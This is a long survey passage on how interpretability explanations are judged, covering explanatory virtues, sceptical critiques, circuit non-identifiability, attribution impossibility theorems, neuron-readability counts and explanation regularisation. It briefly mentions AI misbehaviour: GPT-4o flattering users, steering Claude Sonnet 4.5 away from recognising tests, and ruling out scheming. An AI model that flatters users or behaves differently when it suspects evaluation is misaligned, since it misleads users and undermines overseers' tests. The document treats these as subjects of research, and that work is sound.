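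A sceptical forum post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability researchers often don't know what they are aiming for and rely too much on serendipity, and that even "feature", the field's central concept, has no settled definition. Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven projects but wants them to end in a test on a proxy task. Basic scientists who reject that test need another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

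### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long answered this problem by listing the qualities that make one theory better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this approach to mechanistic interpretability. They call the field a strange science because it studies human-made mathematical objects by experiment. Researchers know every weight of a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but they must still posit things they cannot see directly, such as features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

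Ayonrinde and Jaburi first set conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic at all. It must describe the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Among the explanations that pass, researchers should prefer those with more explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones are:

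- **Accuracy:** the explanation $E$ gives a high probability, $P(x_T \mid E)$, to the data $x_T$ that it was built to explain.
- **Fruitfulness:** it also gives a high probability to new data.
- **Precision:** it makes risky predictions that rule out many possible observations.
- **Unification:** it connects observations that would otherwise look unrelated.
- **Simplicity:** it is short, or posits few things.
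- **Being hard to vary:** nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence.
- **Lawfulness:** it appeals to general principles about neural networks, not only to facts about one network.

Most of these have formulas. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the degree to which $E$ explains them together is

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)},$$

and unification is the average of this quantity over the data that might be observed. Suppose a model fails on long lists and on long quotations. One explanation gives each failure a probability of 1/2 and treats them as unrelated, so it gives the pair a probability of 1/4 and scores 0. Another explanation traces both failures to one mechanism, so that they occur together or not at all. It gives the pair a probability of 1/2 and scores $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit.

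### Whether virtues can rank rival explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a real dispute in which two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Such cases may be common, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations can pass the same strict causal tests.

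The virtues rule out some bad explanations. A complete record of a network's calculation on every input is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it is enormously long, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Because this record still has many virtues, explanations cannot be judged just by how many virtues they have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, but they let researchers weigh the virtues differently for different purposes.

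Simplicity is the hardest to define. One explanation might posit three components that take 1,000 bits each to describe, and a rival might posit ten that take 100 bits each. The first is simpler if researchers count components, but the second is simpler if they count total bits (1,000 against 3,000). Another measure is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such measures can rank explanations differently, and they say that choosing an appropriate one is an open question for interpretability. Researchers usually measure simplicity in sparse autoencoders by counting active features, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

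The formula for being hard to vary comes closest to a single score. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

$$hv(E) = \log_2 P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If $k$ counts bits, this is very nearly ARC's total surprise with the sign reversed. But an explanation counts as hard to vary as long as no small edit improves it, and two contradictory explanations can both meet it, just as two mountains can both have summits. Researchers could compare the heights of the summits, but only after choosing $k$ and deciding what probability a circuit diagram gives to the data.

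The virtues can therefore rule out some explanations, but they can't decide between close rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly use them to grade methods, such as sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, by how much weight each method gives to each virtue. They favour compact proofs, which measure accuracy and simplicity directly, and criticise work on circuits for rarely connecting one circuit to another. This helps researchers choose what to work on, but it doesn't help them decide which of the two teams was right.

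In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further and accept that the ideal explanation depends on its reader. Someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model crudely, and what counts as precise also depends on the purpose. Their account was supposed to work without a goal, but it now needs one to set the standard of precision.

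According to the same paper, the whole field depends on a conjecture called Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that people could understand most of what matters in how a network behaves, given enough time and good tools. This would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of explanation could make a person understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguing for the conjecture to future work. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts are slight evidence for it, though concepts that people failed to learn would have been less likely to make news.

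### Pursuing the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a sceptical argument that doesn't need to deny Explanatory Optimism. Her premises are that the term "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fairness, which they can pursue directly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the paper in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

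The first premise is plausible but proves little alone. Lipton also found the term ill-defined, but concluded only that anyone who uses it should say specifically what they mean by it. The argument depends on the second premise. A lender worried about discrimination can compare the model's error rates across groups without looking inside it, and the result will be more informative than a heat map. The forum post similarly claims that whatever safety researchers want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

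Direct testing works for aims that people can state and measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that other aims need explanations, which can expose gaps in how someone has stated the problem. In the pneumonia case, a hospital could have tested directly whether its model underrated the risk to patients with asthma, but only if someone had first suspected it. A doctor who read the model's rule could raise that suspicion, and the hospital could then test it. Krishnan's argument is therefore strong against using explanations to verify known requirements, but weaker against using them to discover missing ones.

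### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a faithful account of a large model cannot be short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and a billion times smaller. If a text that short captured the model's behaviour, they reason, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A summary could keep the main patterns but would lose the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

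They compare AI models to other complex systems, which scientists usually study through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. They also say that the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, from 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset.

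The argument about size holds only if a single explanation must cover the whole model and fit in one person's short-term memory. Few sciences meet that standard. No biologist can hold an entire cell in mind, but biologists can look up any part of what the field knows. An explanation can also describe how a model works without listing everything the model contains. Gao's circuit for quotation marks is short because it covers only one narrow behaviour.

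However, the argument still largely holds against a guarantee of safety. Ruling out scheming requires accounting for rare cases, which a short description leaves out. ARC accepts this premise but avoids the conclusion by not requiring that a human be able to understand the explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to study models' internals, but from the top down. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from "this is a test" used this approach. But a single direction for honesty, like a circuit, is a drastic compression of a terabyte-sized model, and they don't explain why it would lose fewer rare cases. Its advantage is that researchers can easily test its effects,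 which gives them reason to trust the test results.

### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects instead to building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and nobody would need both. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge can't tell which cases those are.

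A model that imitates another almost perfectly can still misdescribe how it works. COMPAS is a proprietary tool used by American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate it, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it possible that COMPAS doesn't use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the approximation would predict COMPAS's scores while giving the wrong reasons for them.

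Rudin's proof that explanations must be wrong does not rule out explanations that are incomplete but true. For example, "This model never raises a person's risk score for having fewer past arrests" could be exactly true of a very complicated model, and far shorter than the model. Similarly, an algorithm that passed every interchange intervention would leave out much of the network's detail but correctly describe the steps it included. Rudin's objection applies fully to imitations, which were the most common kind of explanation when she wrote, but only partly to claims about a mechanism.

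Her recommendation can stand without the slogan because she claims that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. Where that is true, an opaque model has no advantage to offset its risks. She limits the claim to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and she reports that a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. A long questionnaire also leaves more room for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

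She also argues that readability can increase accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing problems in the data and starting again, so the explanations improved the models through the people who read them. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse and readable.

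Most of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and she has spent her career building readable models, so she is probably better at it than most. Her view seems to conflict with Lipton's warning about the drawbacks of transparency in medicine, but she says only that a trade-off between readability and performance isn't inevitable, and she grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. For language models, the trade-off currently exists. Gao's weight-sparse transformers are only partly readable, and they need far more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Rudin's advice is therefore sound for a court or a bank with a table of data, but it doesn't provide a readable model that could replace a chatbot.

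### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped to develop causal abstraction, answered the sceptics in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He first addresses the claim that the best models must be uninterpretable, or that faithful explanations grow with the model until they are useless. This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not daunted by studying those.

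This reply is hasty. People designed the training procedure but not the weights it produced, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that complete knowledge of a network's parts has not led to an understanding of the whole. The comparison with biology better supports partial explanations, which have served biologists well, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a complete explanation.

Potts disagrees with the view that AI is engineering and can manage without theory, pointing out that structural engineers need models of wind. He grants that it may be reasonable to put more effort into improving AI models for now, but says people who hold this view should hope that someone else is working on theory. He also argues that defining interpretability as only analysis is too narrow, since its best methods can be used to improve models directly.

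Other sceptics say that interpretability has not improved models, and Potts responds by listing improvements that he credits to it. He also counts the informal analysis behind most advances in AI as interpretability. That definition makes his case much easier to defend, and it illustrates Krishnan's complaint about the word "interpretability".

Potts then considers the Bitter Lesson, the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods given more computation eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. He argues that insights from interpretability can also reveal which simple method will scale, so they don't have to lead to systems built around human knowledge.

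Potts ends with the objection he finds hardest, that interpretability is not making AI safer, and he mostly concedes it. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. Developers noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). As far as is publicly known, they did not use any analysis of circuits or activations. "I still don't have a success story to point to here," he writes. He applies a stricter standard here than in his list of improvements, where he counted informal analysis as interpretability.

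If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he thinks such tests will inevitably begin to fail as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the following month, dealt with an early failure of this kind, but it relied on steering, which is some way short of the deep theory Potts hopes for.

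## Whether the formal tests pick out the right explanation

Steering can expose a fault in a model even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Researchers who claim to have found the mechanism need more evidence, which usually comes from formal tests such as ablation and interchange interventions. Such a test can define success only if wrong explanations fail it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, a test makes explanations identifiable if only one can pass, apart from trivial variants such as the same circuit with its neurons listed in a different order.

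### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The paper follows two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what each part computes. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for the activations that carry out its steps, using interchange interventions to judge the match.

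Neither strategy led to a unique answer. The XOR network contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average more than 500 consistent readings as a set of logical operations. There were so many readings partly because neurons output numbers, so a researcher must decide which numbers stand for "true" before saying which operation a neuron performs. Several algorithms also passed the interchange tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match several different groups of activations. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both are right on all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ, and an account of the mechanism should identify the steps the network takes.

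XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a false explanation. Larger tasks offer more chances, but larger networks also contain far more candidate explanations, too many to list.

Some ambiguity comes from the training data rather than the network. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or detecting men, which would not. No sentence from the training data can show which one it detects, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

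Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, the choice between them has no practical consequences. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers can run it and compare the result with the predictions. But they can only do this if they know about both explanations, and papers usually present a circuit without an alternative.

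A coarse description of a model may be unique even when the detailed one is not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations may learn different individual features that lie in the same broader sets of directions. If this holds widely, "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it" could be a safer claim than one that lists the 26 attention heads involved.

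### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

To apply causal abstraction, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The simplest map matches each variable to a neuron. Rotating the axes of the activation space gives researchers more freedom, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers use all of that freedom.

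They proved that a network then matches every algorithm that gives the same answers. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, with some to spare.
- The network gives the right answers and has enough layers for the algorithm's steps.

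The adding network from the discussion of causal abstraction shows roughly how this works. Suppose the network computes $a + b$ first, and someone claims that it computes $b + c$ first. Swapping activations from the run on (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) normally exposes the mistake, because the network outputs 12 and would output 13 if the claim were true. With an unrestricted map, the false claim can pass this test because the map can compute $b + c$ itself. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can assign the pattern for (4, 5, 7) the value $b + c = 12$. After the swap, it can translate the result back into activations that make the rest of the network output 13.

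The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences about Mary and John. With a sufficiently flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. This score did not reflect a mechanism for the task, because the models had not been trained.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, as most published work already does. This restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks store features as directions in their activations. The theorem doesn't overturn results obtained with linear maps, but it means that a high score supports the algorithm only if the network stores its variables linearly, which the test itself can't establish. If a network stored a variable in a curved or tangled way, a test limited to linear maps would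 reject the correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a more complicated map nearly always fits better, and they see no principled limit on how complicated the map should be.

An untrained network is an easy control for any method of this kind. If the method finds equally good structure in random weights, its results don't show that training put the structure there. Sparse autoencoders need the same control, because common summary scores often don't show whether an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

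### Tests that change what they test

Circuit tests by ablation have a different weakness. Replacing the signals from outside the circuit gives the parts inside it inputs they would never receive in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Neuroscientists have met a similar problem in experiments described by Hu and colleagues. Silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain stopped the bird's singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region stopped it only temporarily. Suddenly silencing the region had disrupted other circuits that depended on its signals, so the experiment overstated the region's own role in singing.

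Geng and colleagues tested whether context distortion leads researchers to prefer the wrong circuit. They scored each circuit $S$ by its faithfulness, in the sense of how closely its output probabilities match those of the whole model $M$:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The team then used new prompts to measure $Q(S)$, the share on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model. On a task about years, $Q$ was instead the share of sensible completions. Faithfulness misranks two circuits if the one with the lower $Q$ gets the better faithfulness score. The team compared only circuits of equal size, so a higher $Q$ could not come just from keeping more of the network.

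The candidates came from four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran them on four tasks for pretrained language models, including the one about Mary and John. Faithfulness preferred the worse circuit in the following shares of pairs:

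| Search method | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column, with its range of 13.2% to 24.4%, covers the mildest of the three treatments, because it uses real activations, as causal scrubbing does. The errors there were frequent but small: on average, the preferred circuit agreed with the model on about 1 to 2 percentage points fewer prompts than its rival. The test set had 100 prompts, each run with three sets of replacement signals, so a one-point gap can amount to about three answers, and some of these misrankings may be noise. The errors were sometimes much larger when zeros replaced the activations, averaging nearly 12 points for Edge-SP.

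Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't remove the problem. Two other common scores, which compare the right answer with the alternatives, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs when the signals came from another prompt, compared with 18.0% for the KL score. Geng and colleagues also produced misrankings without using a search method, by swapping parts of published circuits for parts outside them.

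To test their explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs, all with a gap of at least half a point, and restored some of the intact model's signals where the test had replaced them. In 96 pairs, this reversed the wrong preference, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that replacement signals affect the ranking. However, the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair. It also covered only pairs the score had ranked wrongly, so it does not show how often the same restorations would reverse a correct ranking.

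The study's measure of behaviour also depends on replacement, since $Q$ uses signals from another prompt. By this measure, the published circuit for completing Python documentation agrees with the model on only 34% of test prompts, while the published circuit for Mary and John agrees on 99%. Either the first circuit is a poor account of the model, or the test disrupts it more than it disrupts the second. $Q$ can't distinguish these two cases, so the study is better evidence that circuit scores disagree than that one of them is right.

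### What attributions cannot tell

Attributions face a mathematical limit of their own. Several popular methods share two properties, which sound desirable. One is completeness, which requires the scores of all the inputs to add up to the difference between the model's output on this input, $x$, and its output on a baseline $x_0$, such as a blank image:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

The other is linearity, which requires the scores for the sum of two models to be the sum of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. SHAP averages what each input adds over all combinations of the other inputs, and its baseline is the model's average output. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

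Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using such scores to infer how a model behaves may work no better than random guessing. The result covers three common uses: predicting how the output would respond to changes in the input, finding spurious cues, and advising people how to get a different decision. It applies to any sufficiently rich class of models, including neural networks.

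A model with a single input shows why. Take the baseline $x_0 = 0$ and the actual input $x = 1$, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the input a score of 1 for both. Someone who reads this score as "raising $x$ raises the output" is right about $f$ but wrong about $g$, which falls to 0.88 when $x$ rises to 1.1. Completeness guarantees only that the score matches the total difference from the baseline. The score doesn't measure the slope at the input, which a rejected loan applicant needs to know.

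The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads people on most real models, and for a model that is a plain weighted sum, a SHAP score has a clear meaning. Several other uses survive:

- A complete attribution still accounts for the total difference from the baseline.
- The ordinary gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it does give the effect of a tiny change.
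- A heat map can still suggest a hypothesis, as long as the researcher tests it some other way.
- For a well-defined question, simply running the model repeatedly can beat more complex attribution methods. Two runs, at 1 and 1.1, distinguish $f$ from $g$.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) explains more generally what went wrong. An explanation is a statistic that summarises a complicated function, as an average summarises a dataset, and it helps only if people know which question it answers. When mathematicians formalised computability, several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a strong reason to think they captured the idea. Attribution methods, by contrast, give very different answers to "which inputs were important?", so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

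Another way to justify a definition is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one formula has them. SHAP is justified this way, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a unique formula can still fail to answer the user's question. Bordt and colleagues contrast attributions with counterfactual explanations, which hold only for one case but have a clear meaning.

### Counting readable neurons

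In 2023, researchers counted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpreted. By 2026, one of them put the share for the same model at about 70%.

The lower figure comes from the 2023 paper *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons, then predict from the description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The score is roughly the correlation between predicted and real activations. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that scored above 0.7, which means the description accounted for about half of the variation or more. The texts were a mixture of random ones and those that activated the neuron most. On random texts alone, the share was 0.2%, about an eighth as large.

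Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on neurons too early. Researchers had concluded that many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a person could invent a common theme for almost any two pictures, but "V shape" also had to fit pictures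 other than the cats and cars it was meant to explain.

The 70% comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, and the sampling error of about 4 percentage points is too small to explain the gap. The tools improved and the criterion changed. Cammarata worked alongside modern AI systems, which can investigate a neuron much more thoroughly than GPT-4 did when it wrote a single description. The 2023 team tested whether a description predicted the neuron's activations, while the new count is of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning that covers its strongest responses and still respond weakly to many other things, which would lower the description's score on a prediction test.

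Cammarata's better-known figure is even harder to compare with the old one, because the model and the unit of counting both differ from 2023. For Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two poles with one main job each. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* praises the work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

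Cammarata himself says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as "one thing", and he wants readers to take it as a broad indication. His idea of one thing is broad. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats the result as a single meaning with offshoots. This reasonably describes how the neuron developed, but somebody who saw only the finished neuron could fairly call it polysemantic.

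Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this objection. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples look polysemantic to him. He also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, which would be a problem even if the definition were agreed. For example, the neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. A count of readable neurons doesn't cover such combinations.

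Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) moved back towards prediction in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and had AI agents write descriptions. A model using the descriptions could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that such a repair could undo. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

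They also found that a network uses few neurons at a time. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the layers they studied, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which makes larger models look cleaner. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, which makes them harder to read. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to check every active neuron.

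Whether a neuron seems to mix concepts can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes computer security with the Bible, but it adds the name "John" to the output both times. Judged by output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

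### Networks with known mechanisms

These disputes are hard to settle on ordinary models because nobody knows the right explanation, but researchers can build networks whose mechanisms they know in advance. Tracr, for example, translates a program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly artificial networks with specified circuits, and MIB is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables. If a formal test ranks another explanation above the known one, researchers can tell that the test has failed without first agreeing on criteria.

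In nine of the ten InterpBench networks that Geng and colleagues included, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the model on more test prompts, on average, than the known mechanism did. The margins were small, at most about 2.5 points, and the known circuits still scored at least 97%. But a researcher who chose by $Q$ would have rejected the true mechanism for a circuit that matched the model slightly more often. Benchmarks of this kind should therefore also score how much of the known mechanism an explanation recovers.

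Networks built to contain a known mechanism may be tidier than trained ones. Among circuits from the search methods, with signals taken from another prompt, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs on the pretrained language models and 8.7% on the built networks in InterpBench. The tasks and models differ, so the gap could have several causes, but it suggests that tests may do worse on trained networks than on built ones. Success on a known mechanism is therefore only moderate evidence for a test, though failure is strong evidence against it.

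Known mechanisms could also help researchers agree on limits for alignment maps. A class of maps is too permissive if it lets a false algorithm match a compiled network, and too strict if it rejects the program the network was compiled from. Researchers could fix the class in advance, test each map on inputs not used to fit it, and report how well the same class does on an untrained copy of the network. They could also count the map's complexity in bits against it, as surprise accounting does for explanations, so that a map scores worse if it does computation that the algorithm is supposed to do. Choosing the class would still take judgement for large models, which may store some variables in ways that no built network does.

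## Whether training on explanations improves generalisation and robustness

Developers who find that a cat classifier relies on the sofa in a photo can retrain it with a penalty for doing so. In this method, called explanation regularisation, the training program computes an explanation of each prediction and adds to the loss when the explanation disagrees with the reasons a person thinks the model should use. Developers hope the model will then stop relying on spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, and so do better on new kinds of data.

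The method uses both an explanation of the model and a person's knowledge of which parts of the input matter to train the model. Under δ-interpretability, a gain counts no matter which one produced it. But if the person's knowledge would have helped just as much without the explanation, the gain is not evidence that understanding a model improves it.

### The loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, the sensitivity that a simple saliency map shows, as the explanation. A person fills in a table $A$ with a row for every training example and a column for every input. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

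$$L(w) = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i w_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's probability for answer $k$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second penalises the squared gradient wherever the person wrote a 1, and is zero if the table is empty. The third keeps the weights small, as is common in training. Ross and colleagues shrank gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them on relevant ones because a confident model can correctly have small gradients even on inputs that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

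Suppose a cat classifier has only two inputs. $x_1$ is 1 if the animal has pointed ears and −1 if it doesn't, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a sofa and −1 if there isn't. In the training photographs, every cat has pointed ears and sits on a sofa, and no other animal does either. The model computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives "cat" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A person marks the sofa as irrelevant in every photograph. For this model, the second term works out to $\lambda_1(1-2p)^2w_2^2$ per photograph. Here are three possible settings of the weights:

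| Weights (ears, sofa) | Prediction error per photograph | $(1-2p)^2w_2^2$ | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Probability of "cat" for a cat in a garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 3.72 | 8 | 50% |
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0 | 16 | 98% |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 14.87 | 16 | 2% |

All three settings have the same prediction error, because the ears and the sofa always agree in training. Weight decay slightly favours the first, so an ordinary training run would learn to use the sofa as much as the ears. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the $\lambda_2$ of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used, the second setting has the lowest total loss, and it is the only one that recognises a cat in a garden. This result depends on the person's marks, because if they had marked the ears instead, the same loss would have trained the model to detect the sofa.

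### Decoys and skin lesions

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with cues they planted. One test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which their small network was 96% accurate. They put a grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy rose to 99.6% in training and fell to 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

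In another test, they attached measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower species always matched the diagnosis. A network trained on this mixture was right 92% of the time, but only 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with and without them.

The penalty can work with few marked images. In a third dataset, either of two rules gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels for that rule made the network switch to the other. The switch required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training step included some marked images.

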